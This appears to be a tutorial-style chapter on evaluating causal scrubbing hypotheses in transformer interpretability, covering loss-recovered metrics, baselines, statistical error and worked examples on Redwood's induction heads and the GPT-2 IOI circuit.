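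A newer script for IOI comes with *A01 — Structural Causal Models (Pearl Causal Hierarchy)*, a page of documentation for a set of interpretability tests. The script scores a hypothesis by KL divergence, which measures how far the scrubbed model's probabilities for all possible next tokens are from the original model's. Zero means they are identical. Its scores are therefore not comparable with Redwood's percentages or with a logit difference, which only involves two names. The example command uses 20 prompts, enough to check that the code runs but too few for a reliable score.

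For students writing their own version, the fiddly part is usually replacing activations in the middle of a run. This requires hooks, functions that run when the model reaches a chosen component. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* introduces `circuitry`, a package that handles much of this. It builds on TransformerLens, a library for reading and editing a transformer's activations. For a two-layer model and the version with two texts, writing out the forward pass by hand may be simpler.

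### Checks before trusting a score

A bug in the code can look like a flaw in the hypothesis, since both lower the score. Two checks follow from Redwood's setup for the induction test.

The first check is to use each text as its own partner. The scrubbed model should then have the same loss as the original model, apart from rounding error. That loss was 0.160 in *causal scrubbing results on induction heads*. If the losses differ, the rewritten graph isn't equivalent to the model, perhaps because it omits a head or adds a bias term twice.

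The second is to scrub everything the hypothesis covers by computing the induction heads' queries, keys and values all from the other text. This should give the ablated baseline loss of 0.213. With the same pairings, the two losses should match exactly, and a lower loss probably means that some path still carries activations from the real text.

Code can pass both checks and still be wrong. If a student swaps the rules for queries and keys, neither check will detect the error, because in both the queries and keys are computed from the same text. The checks would also miss the mistake in the draft's pseudocode. When every draw is the same example, it makes no difference which node has to agree, and when nothing is important, the faulty line never runs.

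To catch such errors, we need a model whose mechanism we already know. The post *practical pitfalls of causal scrubbing* evaluates the method on synthetic graphs of this kind, and a student can do the same with the toy model. Suppose that each of the three numbers is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to 9, that the model really does compute "A or B", and that the labels are always right. We can then work out how often the scrubbed model should agree with the label:

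| Hypothesis | Expected agreement | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A and B both matter | 100% | The hypothesis is correct |
| Only A matters | 80.8% | Always right when the first number is above 3 (60% of cases); otherwise B's answer is random and is right 52% of the time |
| Nothing matters | 73.1% | The answer and the label are unrelated, but each is true 84% of the time |

With the draft's mistake, the code would score below 100% on the correct hypothesis.

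## Scoring how much is left unexplained

A scrubbed model's loss means little by itself. A loss of 0.5 could be almost the same as the original model's or ten times higher. Redwood's researchers therefore place it on a scale between two other losses:

loss recovered = (baseline loss − scrubbed loss) / (baseline loss − original loss)

The baseline is the model's loss after the researcher breaks the behaviour, for instance by feeding the relevant heads unrelated text. A scrubbed model scores 0% if its loss is no better than the baseline and 100% if it matches the original model's loss.

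The score can be negative or exceed 100%, so *causal scrubbing results on induction heads* warns against reading it as a fraction. It is negative when the scrubbed model does worse than the baseline, for example because the swaps make it assign high probability to wrong answers. It exceeds 100% when the swaps happen to improve the model's predictions. A score of 110% is not better than 100%, since the hypothesis implies that the swaps make no difference.

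Similar measures can give scores far above 100%. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) looks for circuits that handle garden-path sentences, which lead readers to a wrong first interpretation. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match with the full model, the circuit for one type of sentence scored 0.20 and another type's scored 3.48. The 3.48 circuit is also a poor match, because it greatly exaggerates the model's preference between two ways of continuing the sentence.

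### Converting a score back into loss

The unexplained part is the scrubbed loss minus the original loss. If a write-up gives only the percentage and the two reference losses, we can recover it:

unexplained part = (1 − loss recovered) × (baseline loss − original loss)

Losses based on the natural logarithm are measured in nats. The numbers below are invented for practice.

| Original | Baseline | Scrubbed | Loss recovered | Unexplained part |
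|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 4.0 | 2.5 | 75% | 0.5 nats |
| 2.0 | 7.0 | 2.5 | 90% | 0.5 nats |
| 2.0 | 4.0 | 4.4 | −20% | 2.4 nats |
| 2.0 | 4.0 | 1.8 | 110% | −0.2 nats |

The top two rows describe the same model and scrubbed loss, and changing only the baseline raises the score from 75% to 90%.

Students can also practise working back from the percentage recovered to the scrubbed loss. If a hypothesis recovers 80% of the loss, with a baseline of 6 nats and an original loss of 1 nat, the unexplained part is 0.2 × (6 − 1) = 1 nat, so the scrubbed loss is 2 nats. An extra nat of loss lowers the geometric mean probability of the correct token to about 37% of its original value, and an extra half nat lowers it to about 61%.

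### Choosing the baseline

In Redwood's induction experiment, the baseline model still works fairly well because only the two induction heads read unrelated text. Its loss is 0.213 nats, against 0.160 for the original model, so the scale from 0% to 100% covers just 0.053 nats. This corresponds to a range of 81% to 85% in the correct token's probability (again a geometric average).

In the parentheses experiment, shuffling the labels raised the loss from 0.0003 to 4.30. The model almost always assigned its answer a probability near 1, so the loss was about 11 nats whenever the shuffled label differed from that answer. One percentage point of loss recovered corresponds to about 80 times as many nats here as in the induction experiment.

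Redwood chose shuffled labels because it wanted to explain why the model guesses as it does. Someone with no explanation could only claim that the model's answers are unrelated to its inputs, and shuffling tests that claim.

The same choice would have been useless for induction. The naive induction hypothesis, which recovered 35%, had a scrubbed loss of about 0.194. Against an invented baseline of 5 nats, it would have scored 99%, but so would the model whose induction heads were given unrelated text. The score therefore couldn't have distinguished the textbook explanation from no explanation. A sensible rule is to choose a baseline that breaks what the hypothesis is meant to explain and leaves everything else working.

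Students who copy a formula from the parentheses study should also check the denominator. Redwood divided by the baseline loss without subtracting the original loss, which made no difference in that study because the original loss was almost zero. On the induction data, doing the same would raise the score from 35% to 84%.

Another possible reference point is a random explanation of the same size. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compares each of its 75 circuits with 100 random sets of edges, and every circuit ranks at the top. The test is therefore easy to pass, but it is useful for catching a meaningless score. In the induction experiment, students could replace the previous-token head in the hypothesis with each of the other seven first-layer heads in turn and see how far the score falls.

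Percentages from different measures can't be compared directly. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, a circuit typically explains 60–80% of "behavioural variance". We can't rank a circuit that explains 70% of that variance against a hypothesis that recovers 70% of the loss.

### When 94% is a poor score

In the review of the IOI work mentioned earlier, Lawrence Chan gives an example with made-up numbers. Random performance on some task is 10 nats, the model reaches 2.1, and the model reduced to what the explanation covers reaches 2.6. The score is

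(10 − 2.6) / (10 − 2.1) = 7.4 / 7.9 ≈ 94%

But a model 100 or 1,000 times smaller might also achieve 2.6 nats. If the behaviour we care about appears only in the most capable models, all of it could be in the missing half nat. Chan describes this as a general problem for circuit research on real models, not one specific to the IOI work.

The high score comes mostly from the weak baseline. Guessing uniformly among 50,000 tokens gives a loss of 10.8 nats, and a model can do much better just by learning which tokens are common. If we used the smaller model's 2.6 nats as the baseline, the same explanation would score 0%.

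In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a model's activations as combinations of a few features from a large learned set. When they replaced GPT-4's residual stream at one layer with the autoencoder's reconstruction, they recovered 98.2% of the loss relative to setting the residual stream to zero. But the resulting loss was what they would expect from a model trained with only 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute.

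Gao and colleagues object to the zero baseline because zeroing the residual stream harms the model so much that even a poor reconstruction scores well. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for sparse autoencoders, still uses this baseline to define loss recovered, though it treats good results on this kind of measure as necessary but not sufficient. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) also reports loss recovered relative to a zero baseline.

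A class can't easily estimate equivalent training compute, but it can run a simpler model on the same data and report its loss next to the other losses. For induction, a one-layer model is a natural choice because the textbook mechanism needs two layers.

### Worse than a constant guess

Redwood's parentheses experiment shows that a respectable percentage can go with a loss that a trivial rule would beat. In the dataset, 26% of the strings were balanced. A rule that ignores the string and always gives "balanced" a probability of 26% has a loss of

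−(0.26 × ln 0.26 + 0.74 × ln 0.74) ≈ 0.573

This constant guess recovers 87% of the loss on Redwood's scale. The table lists it among the hypotheses and includes standard errors for the losses that Redwood estimated by sampling.

| What we score | Loss | Loss recovered | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.0003 | 100% | 100% |
| Three heads and what each checks | 0.30 ± 0.03 | 93% | 91% |
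| The same, plus where two of the heads get their information | 0.55 ± 0.04 | 88% | 87% |
| Constant guess | 0.573 | 87% | 74% |
| Three heads, plus a claim about the third head's input | 0.68 ± 0.05 | 84% | 88% |
| All the claims together | 1.22 ± 0.07 | 72% | 82% |
| Shuffled labels | 4.30 ± 0.12 | 0% | 61% |

The 72% hypothesis has more than twice the loss of the constant guess. The 84% hypothesis also does worse than the guess, and the 88% hypothesis is too close to the guess to tell which is better. Only the broadest hypothesis, at 93%, clearly does better than the guess.

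Redwood's original write-up didn't compare the scrubbed model with the constant guess. One of the researchers pointed this out in a comment and said the comparison should probably have been there, but argued that the 72% hypothesis was still meaningful. The original model is extremely confident, and scrubbing preserves that confidence, so the scrubbed model incurs a large loss whenever the swaps lead it to the wrong answer. The researcher expected that rescaling the scrubbed model's outputs would make it do much better than the constant guess.

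The accuracy figures lend this some support. The scrubbed model is right 82% of the time, while always answering "unbalanced" would be right 74% of the time. If we kept the scrubbed model's answers but gave each a probability of 82%, the loss would be about 0.47, slightly lower than the constant prediction's 0.573. So the hypothesis captures something about how the model tells the strings apart, but the loss doesn't show it. Another commenter replied that nobody else should be expected to care about results worse than a constant prediction without very extensive justification.

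### Errors that cancel out

The loss recovered metric compares average losses, so a hypothesis can score 100% even if the scrubbed model does better than the original on some examples and worse on others.

*Practical pitfalls of causal scrubbing* gives a simple example. A program adds up a list of numbers but mistakenly adds 2 to the total, so its error is always 2. The last number in each list is either 1 or −1, with equal probability. Under the false hypothesis that this last number doesn't matter, the test replaces it with the last number from a random list.

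| Replacement | How often | Scrubbed error | Change from the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same number | 50% | 2 | 0 |
| 1 becomes −1 | 25% | 0 | −2 |
| −1 becomes 1 | 25% | 4 | +2 |

The average error is 2 both before and after scrubbing, so the false hypothesis scores 100%. The gains and losses cancel in this average, but the average absolute change is 1, which reveals the problem.

Errors can cancel only if the original model has room for improvement. The parentheses model had almost none, since its loss was 0.0003, but most language tasks leave far more.

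A commenter under the post suggested averaging the absolute changes instead. Redwood had considered comparing more than the averages but preferred not to, because a hypothesis would then have to explain noise as well. For example, a randomly initialised network produces a different output for every input without doing anything interesting, and a hypothesis would have to account for all of those differences to score well. Another commenter disagreed because a mechanism that looks like noise on one dataset might matter a lot on another.

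Chan thinks the mean logit difference is the right measure for IOI, though he notes that the published circuit does poorly if we average absolute differences. He also accepts that explaining good average performance is not enough for someone who wants to understand a model's failures. Students can report both averages because both come from the same runs.

Splitting the average by type of example can also show where a hypothesis goes wrong. In one version of the parentheses hypothesis, two heads checked only whether the numbers of opening and closing parentheses were equal. The loss was 1.31 on balanced strings and 0.25 on unbalanced ones. Redwood then revised the hypothesis so that these heads also check whether the string starts with an opening parenthesis. The losses fell to 0.65 and 0.18, so most of the improvement was on balanced strings.

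When looking at individual examples, averaging their percentages can be misleading. Suppose the original logit differences on two IOI prompts are 4 and 0.1, and the scrubbed ones are 2 and 0.5. The averages are 2.05 and 1.25, so the scrubbed model keeps 61% of the average logit difference. But the percentages for the two prompts are 50% and 500%, which average to 275%. The second prompt dominates this average because its original logit difference is close to zero.

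In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) mean-ablated everything outside the IOI circuit. Averaging the per-prompt percentages gave substantially higher scores than dividing the averages, and a few prompts scored tens of thousands of percent. They concluded that the circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual prompts, and they recommend looking at the worst cases as well as the average.

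### Spread and standard error

The number after a "±" sign can be either a standard deviation or a standard error. The standard deviation measures how much the examples differ from each other. The standard error measures how precisely we know their average, and for independent examples it equals the standard deviation divided by the square root of the sample size. Testing more examples shrinks only the standard error.

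In the parentheses study, the 72% hypothesis had a loss of 1.22 with a standard error of 0.07, from 2,000 scrubbed inputs, so the standard deviation was about 3. The average is quite precise, but few individual strings have a loss close to it, because the scrubbed model gets most of them right with low loss and some of them badly wrong.

For IOI, Alexandre Variengien reported 50% of the logit difference, with a standard deviation, rather than a standard error, of 57 percentage points. With 100 sentences, the standard error is about 6 points. A reader who mistook the 57 for a standard error would conclude that the experiment had found nothing. Mistaking a standard error for the standard deviation would make the explanation seem to work about equally well on every example.

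Sampling error affects the score more when the gap between the baseline and original losses is small. An error of 0.005 nats in the scrubbed loss would shift the score by about 9 percentage points in the induction experiment, but by about 0.1 percentage points in the parentheses experiment.

The baseline and original losses can have sampling error too, and bootstrapping accounts for it along with the error in the scrubbed loss. Each repetition draws a new sample of the same size from the tested examples, allowing repeats, and recalculates the whole score. After 1,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of the scores give an approximate confidence interval. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) found that circuit research seldom reports uncertainty, and they recommend routine bootstrapping in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*. When they repeated the entire search for a circuit on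 resampled data, they often got quite different circuits. Bootstrapping only the final score would not measure this instability, because it takes the hypothesis as given.

For scores that always lie between 0 and 1, students can work out a sufficient sample size in advance. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, gives a standard formula:

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

Here ε is the margin of error and δ is the accepted chance that the estimate falls outside it. A margin of 5 percentage points with 95% confidence requires 738 independent tests, and a margin of 2 points requires 4,612. The formula is conservative, so fewer tests are often enough. It doesn't apply directly to loss, which has no upper limit, but it would work for the share of prompts on which the scrubbed and original models choose the same name.

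This guarantee holds only if the student fixes the sample size beforehand. Checking the score every 100 prompts and stopping when it looks good makes a lucky result more likely. Asiaee also describes intervals that remain valid under repeated checking, but a fixed sample size is simpler for a class.

### What to report

Miller and colleagues ask researchers to describe their procedure precisely, because small changes in method can move a score a long way. For causal scrubbing, a report should include at least:

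- the original, baseline and scrubbed values in the metric's own units, and how the researcher produced the baseline
- the standard deviation across examples and the standard error of the mean, each labelled
- the number of scrubbed inputs
- the dataset, including any filtering and where the replacement activations came from

Reporting the loss of a constant guess or a simpler model adds one line. For Redwood's most specific parentheses hypothesis, the full statement could read: "We tested 2,000 scrubbed inputs, sampled from 100,000 random strings of which 26% were balanced. Replacement activations came from the same strings. The loss was 0.0003 for the original model, 4.30 with shuffled labels and 1.22 for the scrubbed model (standard deviation about 3, standard error 0.07). The hypothesis recovered 72% of the loss. A constant guess has a loss of 0.573."

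## Worked example: the induction hypothesis, from 35% to 89%

Redwood's researchers tested the textbook induction hypothesis, which scored 35%, and then worked out what it was missing. By the fifth revision, it scored 89%. The revisions are more useful to a student than either score because each one isolates a detail that the textbook explanation leaves out.

### The model and its induction heads

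Redwood's two-layer model has a 256-dimensional residual stream. The training text and the test sequences both came from OpenWebText. Redwood numbers layers and heads from zero, so the previous-token head in the first layer is 0.0, and the two induction heads in the second layer are 1.5 and 1.6.

The model adds positional information to the inputs of queries and keys, but not to the inputs of values, so a head can't simply copy a token's position into the residual stream. This largely prevents the model from using the alternative method of induction, which looks up positions, so that method probably isn't the reason if the textbook hypothesis scores badly.

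On tokens where induction tends to help, the original loss is 0.160 nats and the baseline is 0.213, a gap of 0.053. Loss recovered is the percentage of this gap that a hypothesis explains, so one percentage point equals about 0.0005 nats.

### The textbook hypothesis scores 35%

Redwood first tested the claims about values, keys and queries one at a time, and then tested all three together.

| Input tested | What still came from the real text | Loss recovered | Unexplained part (nats) |
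|---|---|---|---|
| Values | Token embeddings | 90% | 0.005 |
| Keys | The previous token, as read by head 0.0 | 79% | 0.011 |
| Queries | Token embeddings | 51% | 0.026 |
| All three | All of the above | 35% | 0.034 |

The textbook explanation is nearly right about the values but much less accurate about the queries. Cutting the queries off from the first layer removed about half of the induction heads' benefit. This may be surprising, because the query seems simple, needing only to match the current token, while the keys require two heads to work together and Redwood's claim about them was the most detailed.

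A student who ran only the three separate tests might report the average score, 73%, or, more cautiously, the lowest, 51%. Both are far above the joint score of 35%. Subtracting the combined shortfalls (49 + 21 + 10 = 80 points) from 100% gives an estimate of 20%, which is too low.

Multiplying the scores gives 0.51 × 0.79 × 0.90 = 36%, almost exactly the joint score. The same calculation comes within about 1.5 percentage points of the joint score for all five revised hypotheses. We would expect this if each replacement destroyed a fixed proportion of the benefit the others left intact.

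This pattern isn't reliable, though. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod et al., 2023), a follow-up on path patching, a simpler relative of causal scrubbing, tested similar claims about the same three heads with a different metric. Their separate scores were 64%, 49% and 53%. The product is 17%, but the joint score was 28%.

Two replacements together can do less or more damage than the sum of their separate effects. They do less when both cause the same error. For example, if a damaged query makes the head attend to the wrong token, also damaging the value at the right token makes little difference. They do more when one input can compensate for another. Suppose essential information from the first layer can reach a head through either its query or its key. Replacing one of them does no harm, so each claim scores 100% alone, but replacing both could reduce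 the score to 0%, which only the joint test can detect.

The separate scores are still a good guide to what to fix. Here they suggest starting with the queries and leaving the values until last.

### Revision 1: the same tokens by more routes (62%)

First-layer heads often attend partly to the current position, so the induction heads receive several transformed versions of the current token along with its plain embedding. The textbook hypothesis includes only the plain embedding as an input to the queries and values.

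Redwood therefore let all the first-layer heads contribute, but only through their typical behaviour. Each head's input at the relevant position came from the real text, while its attention weights came from the other text. The relevant position was the current one for queries and values and the previous one for keys. The induction heads could then benefit from a first-layer head's general tendency to attend to the current token, but not from any changes in its attention that depend on the particular text. Heads other than 0.0 that attend partly to the previous token could now also contribute to the keys.

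The joint score rose from 35% to 62%, the largest gain of any revision. The score for values reached 97% and stayed there. The main idea of the hypothesis had hardly changed, since a query still depended only on the current token and a key only on the previous one. Much of the original failure came from identifying the right token but allowing its information to travel through too few paths.

### Revision 2: the last three tokens (76%)

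Redwood suspected that two effects excluded by the textbook claims explained what was still missing from the account of the queries and keys. Induction heads may respond more strongly when more than one token matches, and they may do induction more readily for some continuations than for others.

The researchers now let queries and keys depend on the current token and the two before it. This raised the query score from 76% to 87%, the key score from 86% to 91%, and the joint score to 76%. They tried other combinations of positions, and the last three tokens were the smallest set that captured nearly all the effect.

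This supports the idea that earlier context matters, but it doesn't distinguish between Redwood's two explanations. The revision added both the current token and an extra earlier token to the keys, and the published scores don't show how much each contributed.

### Revision 3: four heads left alone (91%)

Some first-layer heads attend to every copy of the current token. At the last " Democratic" in one passage, for example, head 0.2 attended to all the earlier copies of " Democratic" too. Heads 0.2 and 0.5 do this most clearly, and head 0.1 does it to some extent.

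First-layer heads compute their values from token embeddings alone, so attending to five copies of a token gives the same output as attending to one. But when the test takes attention weights from another text, where the copies are in different places or absent, much of the weight falls on unrelated tokens. The scrubbed head then outputs a mixture of the values for " Democratic" and those tokens, while the real head would have output almost entirely the value for " Democratic".

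Head 0.0 has a similar problem, because it sometimes attends to tokens other than the previous one. Redwood therefore ran all four heads on the real text with no restrictions when computing the queries and keys. The query score rose to 98%, the key score to 97% and the joint score to 91%.

The researchers were happy with the score but dissatisfied with the hypothesis because it allowed half of the first-layer heads to pass on any information from the real text. A high score therefore gave little evidence about what information the induction heads needed from those heads.

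### Revision 4: treating copies as the current token (86%)

If attending to copies of a token has the same effect as attending to the token itself, we should be able to say so in the hypothesis. Redwood rewrote the output of heads 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 as a sum:

actual output = output if the head attended only to the current token + the difference

The first term came from the real text and the difference from the other text. This is the rewrite described earlier for an MLP and a student's prediction of it. Here, the prediction is "always attends to the current token".

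Redwood used the rewrite only for the queries and went back to the restrictions of revision 2 for the keys. The query score was 97%, one point below the score with the heads left alone, and the joint score was 86%.

That single point is informative because these heads also do other things. At the token " GOP", head 0.2 attends to " Democratic" and " Party", behaviour that Redwood suspected was related to soft induction. Any such behaviour ends up in the difference term, so it can't contribute much to the queries, at least on this dataset.

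### Revision 5: when the previous-token head looks elsewhere (89%)

The keys were now the weakest part, at 91%, because head 0.0 doesn't always attend to the previous token. In "I've", the tokeniser splits the curly apostrophe into two tokens, and at "ve" the head skips back over both to "I". After "a" or "an" it tends to look two tokens back, and at a full stop it attends more than usual to the full stop itself. If the attention weights come from a text where the head does one of these things, the key loses the information it needs.

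Redwood wrote a simple rule for deciding whether the head's attention at a position is typical:

- It is atypical if the previous token is part of a curly quotation mark or apostrophe.
- It is atypical if the previous token is "a" or "an".
- It is atypical if the current token is a full stop or "to".
- Otherwise it is typical.

The new claim was that only this classification matters. The test could take head 0.0's attention weights from another text only if the rule classified that position the same way in both texts. This is the only step of the induction experiment that requires the texts to match on a feature, so a fixed partner chosen at random isn't enough.

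The rule is crude because it puts full stops and "a" in the same category, although they affect the head differently, and it misses other exceptions. It still raised the key score from 91% to 94% and the joint score from 86% to 89%.

Redwood's closing comparison has the key score rising from 94% to 97%, but the scores listed for the two hypotheses are 91% and 94%. The draft by Chan and colleagues contains the same error. The improvement is three points either way.

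### The six hypotheses side by side

| Hypothesis | Queries | Keys | Values | All together | Unexplained part (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% | 0.034 |
| 1. Typical attention of all first-layer heads | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% | 0.020 |
| 2. Last three tokens | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% | 0.013 |
| 3. Four heads left alone | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% | 0.005 |
| 4. Copies treated as the current token | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% | 0.007 |
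| 5. Typical and atypical attention | 97% | 94% | 97% | 89% | 0.006 |

The final hypothesis does not have the highest score. Redwood accepted a two-point drop between revisions 3 and 5 for a much more specific account. A student who chose by score alone would have picked the vaguest of the revised hypotheses.

The query column helps locate the textbook explanation's mistake. The query figure rose from 51% to 97% without leaving any head unrestricted. Revisions 1 and 4, which both concern the current token arriving in a transformed version, supplied 35 of those 46 points, and only 11 came from looking at earlier tokens. A different order of revisions might divide the points differently, but here about three quarters of the improvement came from better describing how the head reads the current token. "The head looks for the current token" was a fair summary of most of what the queries do, but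 the claim that the query comes only from the token's embedding was badly wrong.

I put less weight on the last few percentage points than on the first jump. Redwood gave no standard errors for these scores, and three points is only 0.0016 nats. The researchers also chose each revision after seeing the previous results and didn't report a final run on fresh text. Overfitting is unlikely to explain the rise from 35% to 62%, since letting more heads contribute is a broad change with nothing to tune. The list of atypical tokens is more likely to be overfitted, because the researchers compiled it by looking for places where head 0.0 didn't behave as expected. A class repeating the experiment could easily set aside some text for a final check.

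### The same heads under a stricter metric

The path patching follow-up shows how much these percentages depend on how we measure them. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues studied a model with the same architecture and the same three heads, and started from nearly the same textbook hypothesis. But they scored every token, including those where induction rarely helps, and averaged the absolute change in loss, so improvements on some tokens couldn't cancel out damage on others.

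The textbook hypothesis scored 28% instead of 35%, even though this version was more permissive about the keys. It allowed the previous-token head to read any earlier token, while Redwood's original test allowed only the previous one. Adding the transformed versions of the relevant tokens raised the score to 49%, and extending the queries and keys to three tokens, again the shortest window that worked well, raised it to 55%.

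To find the rest, the researchers looked at individual tokens where the patched model did worse than the original. Many were words such as "Newport" that had already appeared in the text. This suggested that head 1.5 also does what they called parroting, which means using a word's appearance as evidence that it will appear again. Unlike induction, parroting doesn't require the preceding token to match.

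Parroting requires information about the attended token, so the current token has to reach the head's key. The textbook hypothesis rules out this route. When the researchers allowed it for head 1.5, the score rose to 73.5%. Redwood allowed it in revision 2 because induction might work better for some continuations than for others. Either use would need this route, so the scores show that the information matters but not what the head uses it for.

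The same passage contains a real example of an error that can cancel out in an average. "Newport Folk" appears earlier in the text, so the original model predicts "Folk" after the next "Newport", but the text continues with "Jazz". The patched model does better on this token because it is worse at induction.

The percentage explained also depends on which tokens are tested. On Redwood's induction tokens, the three-token hypothesis left 0.219 nats of a 0.907-nat change unexplained, so it explained 76%. On uncommon words that had occurred before, it left 0.777 of 1.444 nats unexplained, so it explained 46%. These losses are useful mainly for comparing the two groups, because the corresponding losses for the full dataset imply 44% explained, while the paper elsewhere gives 55% for the same hypothesis.

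The 0.907 is also 17 times Redwood's gap of 0.053 for the same kind of token. Cancellation explains some of the difference, but perhaps not all, and the two projects may also have averaged over positions differently. A class that reproduces the percentages but not the losses in nats hasn't necessarily made a mistake.

### Was 35% a surprise?

Redwood called the textbook hypothesis quite incorrect for these heads but didn't find the numbers very surprising. Judging by their guesses, the induction-head researchers it consulted didn't either. The result still became known as a refutation.

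In an online discussion, one participant cited the causal scrubbing results as evidence that induction heads also perform an unspecified amount of other functions. Chris Olah, who helped write the paper that introduced induction heads, objected that an imprecise description of one function is different from evidence of several. Suppose we describe a neuron as a golden retriever detector and later find that it responds to floppy ears on several breeds of dog. Our description was wrong, but the neuron still detects one thing. Olah thought Redwood had mostly refined the description of induction heads, and the other participant conceded that the results probably didn't bear on the question under discussion.

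Olah also said the refinements were unsurprising. The original paper presented matching a single token as the minimal way to build an induction head, and it also described heads that match longer sequences. It classed induction heads as a kind of copying head, so some general copying was not very surprising either.

Olah admitted that the original paper had misread the induction heads in its own two-layer model. To see which heads feed into which, the paper multiplied the relevant weight matrices and measured the size of the product. The software rearranged the matrices to save time, which is valid for calculating eigenvalues but changes the measure of size the paper used. The faulty calculation strongly showed the textbook connection, from the previous-token head to the induction heads' keys, but hid most others. The corrected diagram still shows this connection, but it also shows that two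 of the induction heads rely on a head that attends to the last several tokens.

I think Olah is right that 35% doesn't count against the existence of induction heads, or against the claim that induction is their main function. The parroting result is some evidence for a second function, at least in head 1.5. The correction also makes Redwood's result seem less likely to be peculiar to one network, because the two teams studied different models with different methods, one reading weights and the other swapping activations, and both found that induction heads draw on several recent tokens. The model that was supposed to illustrate the minimal mechanism turned out to be more complicated, so students shouldn't assume that there is a trained network that uses only the textbook version.

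### What induction heads match in other models

Later research mostly supports the view that induction heads use more context than the textbook explanation allows. In *Not all induction heads are created equal*, Saanum and Schulz (2025) studied five induction heads in the language model Qwen2.5-1.5B. They scrambled the tokens of a Shakespeare phrase into three different orders and showed the model each of the three sequences three times, in a mixed order. A head that matched only the current token would attend equally to the tokens that had followed it in all three sequences. Most of the heads instead came to favour the sequence the model was reading.

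The heads also differed from each other. When the original phrase repeated seven times, one head attended most to the latest repetition, another attended most to the first, and a third spread its attention over all of them. Observing attention patterns on variations of one phrase gives weaker evidence than an intervention, but a query built from a single token's embedding could hardly produce these patterns.

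Oskin (2026), in *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models*, surveyed all 1,024 heads of Mistral-7B on passages from novels and found 107 that clearly favoured places where one token matched. For 101 of them, the preference grew by at least half when the match was longer. A pooled measure of the preference rose from 1.72 for one matching token to 3.80 for two and 6.08 for three. But match length does not fully explain which places the heads favoured. For the heads best at finding something useful to copy, a rule that always chose the longest match picked the same place only about half the time.

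Combining matches of different lengths makes statistical sense because a long match is a better guide to what comes next, but often there isn't one. Older language models based on counting word sequences blended predictions from long and short contexts for this reason. *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (2026) proves that a two-layer induction circuit can do a version of this by giving partial matches partial weight. Trained models did rely on this kind of soft matching, but they used it differently depending on whether the text began with a special start marker.

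*What Survives the Reset* (2026) reports a parallel to Redwood's finding about self-attending heads. It traces the inputs to induction heads in language models with 127 million parameters. The keys depend on two previous-token heads, and removing both cut one induction head's score from 0.70 to 0.01. The queries come through the first MLP and a first-layer head that attends to its own position. The textbook account of the keys therefore holds, but the query again uses a processed version of the current token. Redwood's model had no MLPs, so first-layer heads did all of this processing.

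In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) distinguish token induction heads, which copy text token by token, from concept induction heads, which copy the meaning of a whole word. When they disabled the token heads in Llama-2-7b, the model paraphrased passages it would otherwise have repeated exactly. Disabling the concept heads mainly hurt performance on tasks such as translation. A few heads in each model seem to do both. A hypothesis about which tokens reach the keys and queries could score 100% and still miss this distinction, because it doesn't specify what the head does with the value.

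### Why the 35% doesn't transfer to GPT-2 small

The 35% figure for the textbook explanation comes from Redwood's experiment on two heads in one two-layer model. The experiment used web text filtered for tokens where induction helps, and its baseline gave those two heads another text as input. The result doesn't show that the explanation accounts for 35% of induction in GPT-2 small, where students often meet induction heads. A similar hypothesis scored 28% when only the tokens and the metric changed.

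An induction head in GPT-2 small also has many more possible sources of information. Head 5.5, for instance, comes after five full layers. Not counting positional information, each of its inputs is a sum of 66 terms (the token embedding, 60 attention heads and 5 MLPs), compared with nine for Redwood's induction heads. GPT-2 small adds its positional embeddings directly to the residual stream, so the alternative method of looking up a position and moving one step forward is possible again. The textbook hypothesis could do better or worse in GPT-2 small. A student who wants a number for that model has to choose the heads, measure a new baseline and run the joint test on it.

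## Worked example: the indirect object identification circuit, from 87% to 50% and 22%

Unlike the induction scores, which come from a full write-up, the IOI scores come from a forum comment that Alexandre Variengien posted under Redwood's companion post to the IOI paper. The comment describes two experiments in a few lines each, so readers have to work out some details themselves.

### The published circuit

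Wang and colleagues found the circuit by starting at the logits and tracing influences backwards. Each of the circuit's 26 entries is a head at a particular position in the sentence, and together they make up 1.1% of all head-position pairs. The table uses the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and numbers layers and heads from zero.

| Class | Heads | Position | Job |
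|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | The token after the first "John" | Copy information about "John" one place forward |
| Duplicate Token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | Second "John" | Find the first "John" |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Second "John" | Find the token after the first "John" |
| S-Inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Final token | Steer the Name Movers away from "John" |
| Name Mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Final token | Copy "Mary" to the output |
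| Backup Name Mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Final token | Take over when the Name Movers are missing |
| Negative Name Mover | 10.7, 11.10 | Final token | Lower the score of the name they attend to |

One version of the abstract by Wang and colleagues gives 28 heads, so students may see both numbers. Which heads to include in the circuit is partly a matter of choice. The eight backup heads, for example, are those that had an effect above 2% once the Name Movers were removed and didn't already belong to another class. Only four of them behave much like Name Movers.

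The paper also investigates what the S-Inhibition Heads tell the Name Movers. Wang and colleagues replaced these heads' outputs with outputs from altered sentences. When the other sentence had random names in the same places, the logit difference fell from 3.55 to 2.45. When it kept the repeated name but swapped the positions of the first two names, the logit difference fell to −0.99, so the model now preferred the wrong name. A simple formula fits all six combinations they tried fairly well:

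logit difference ≈ 2.31 × position signal + 0.99 × name signal

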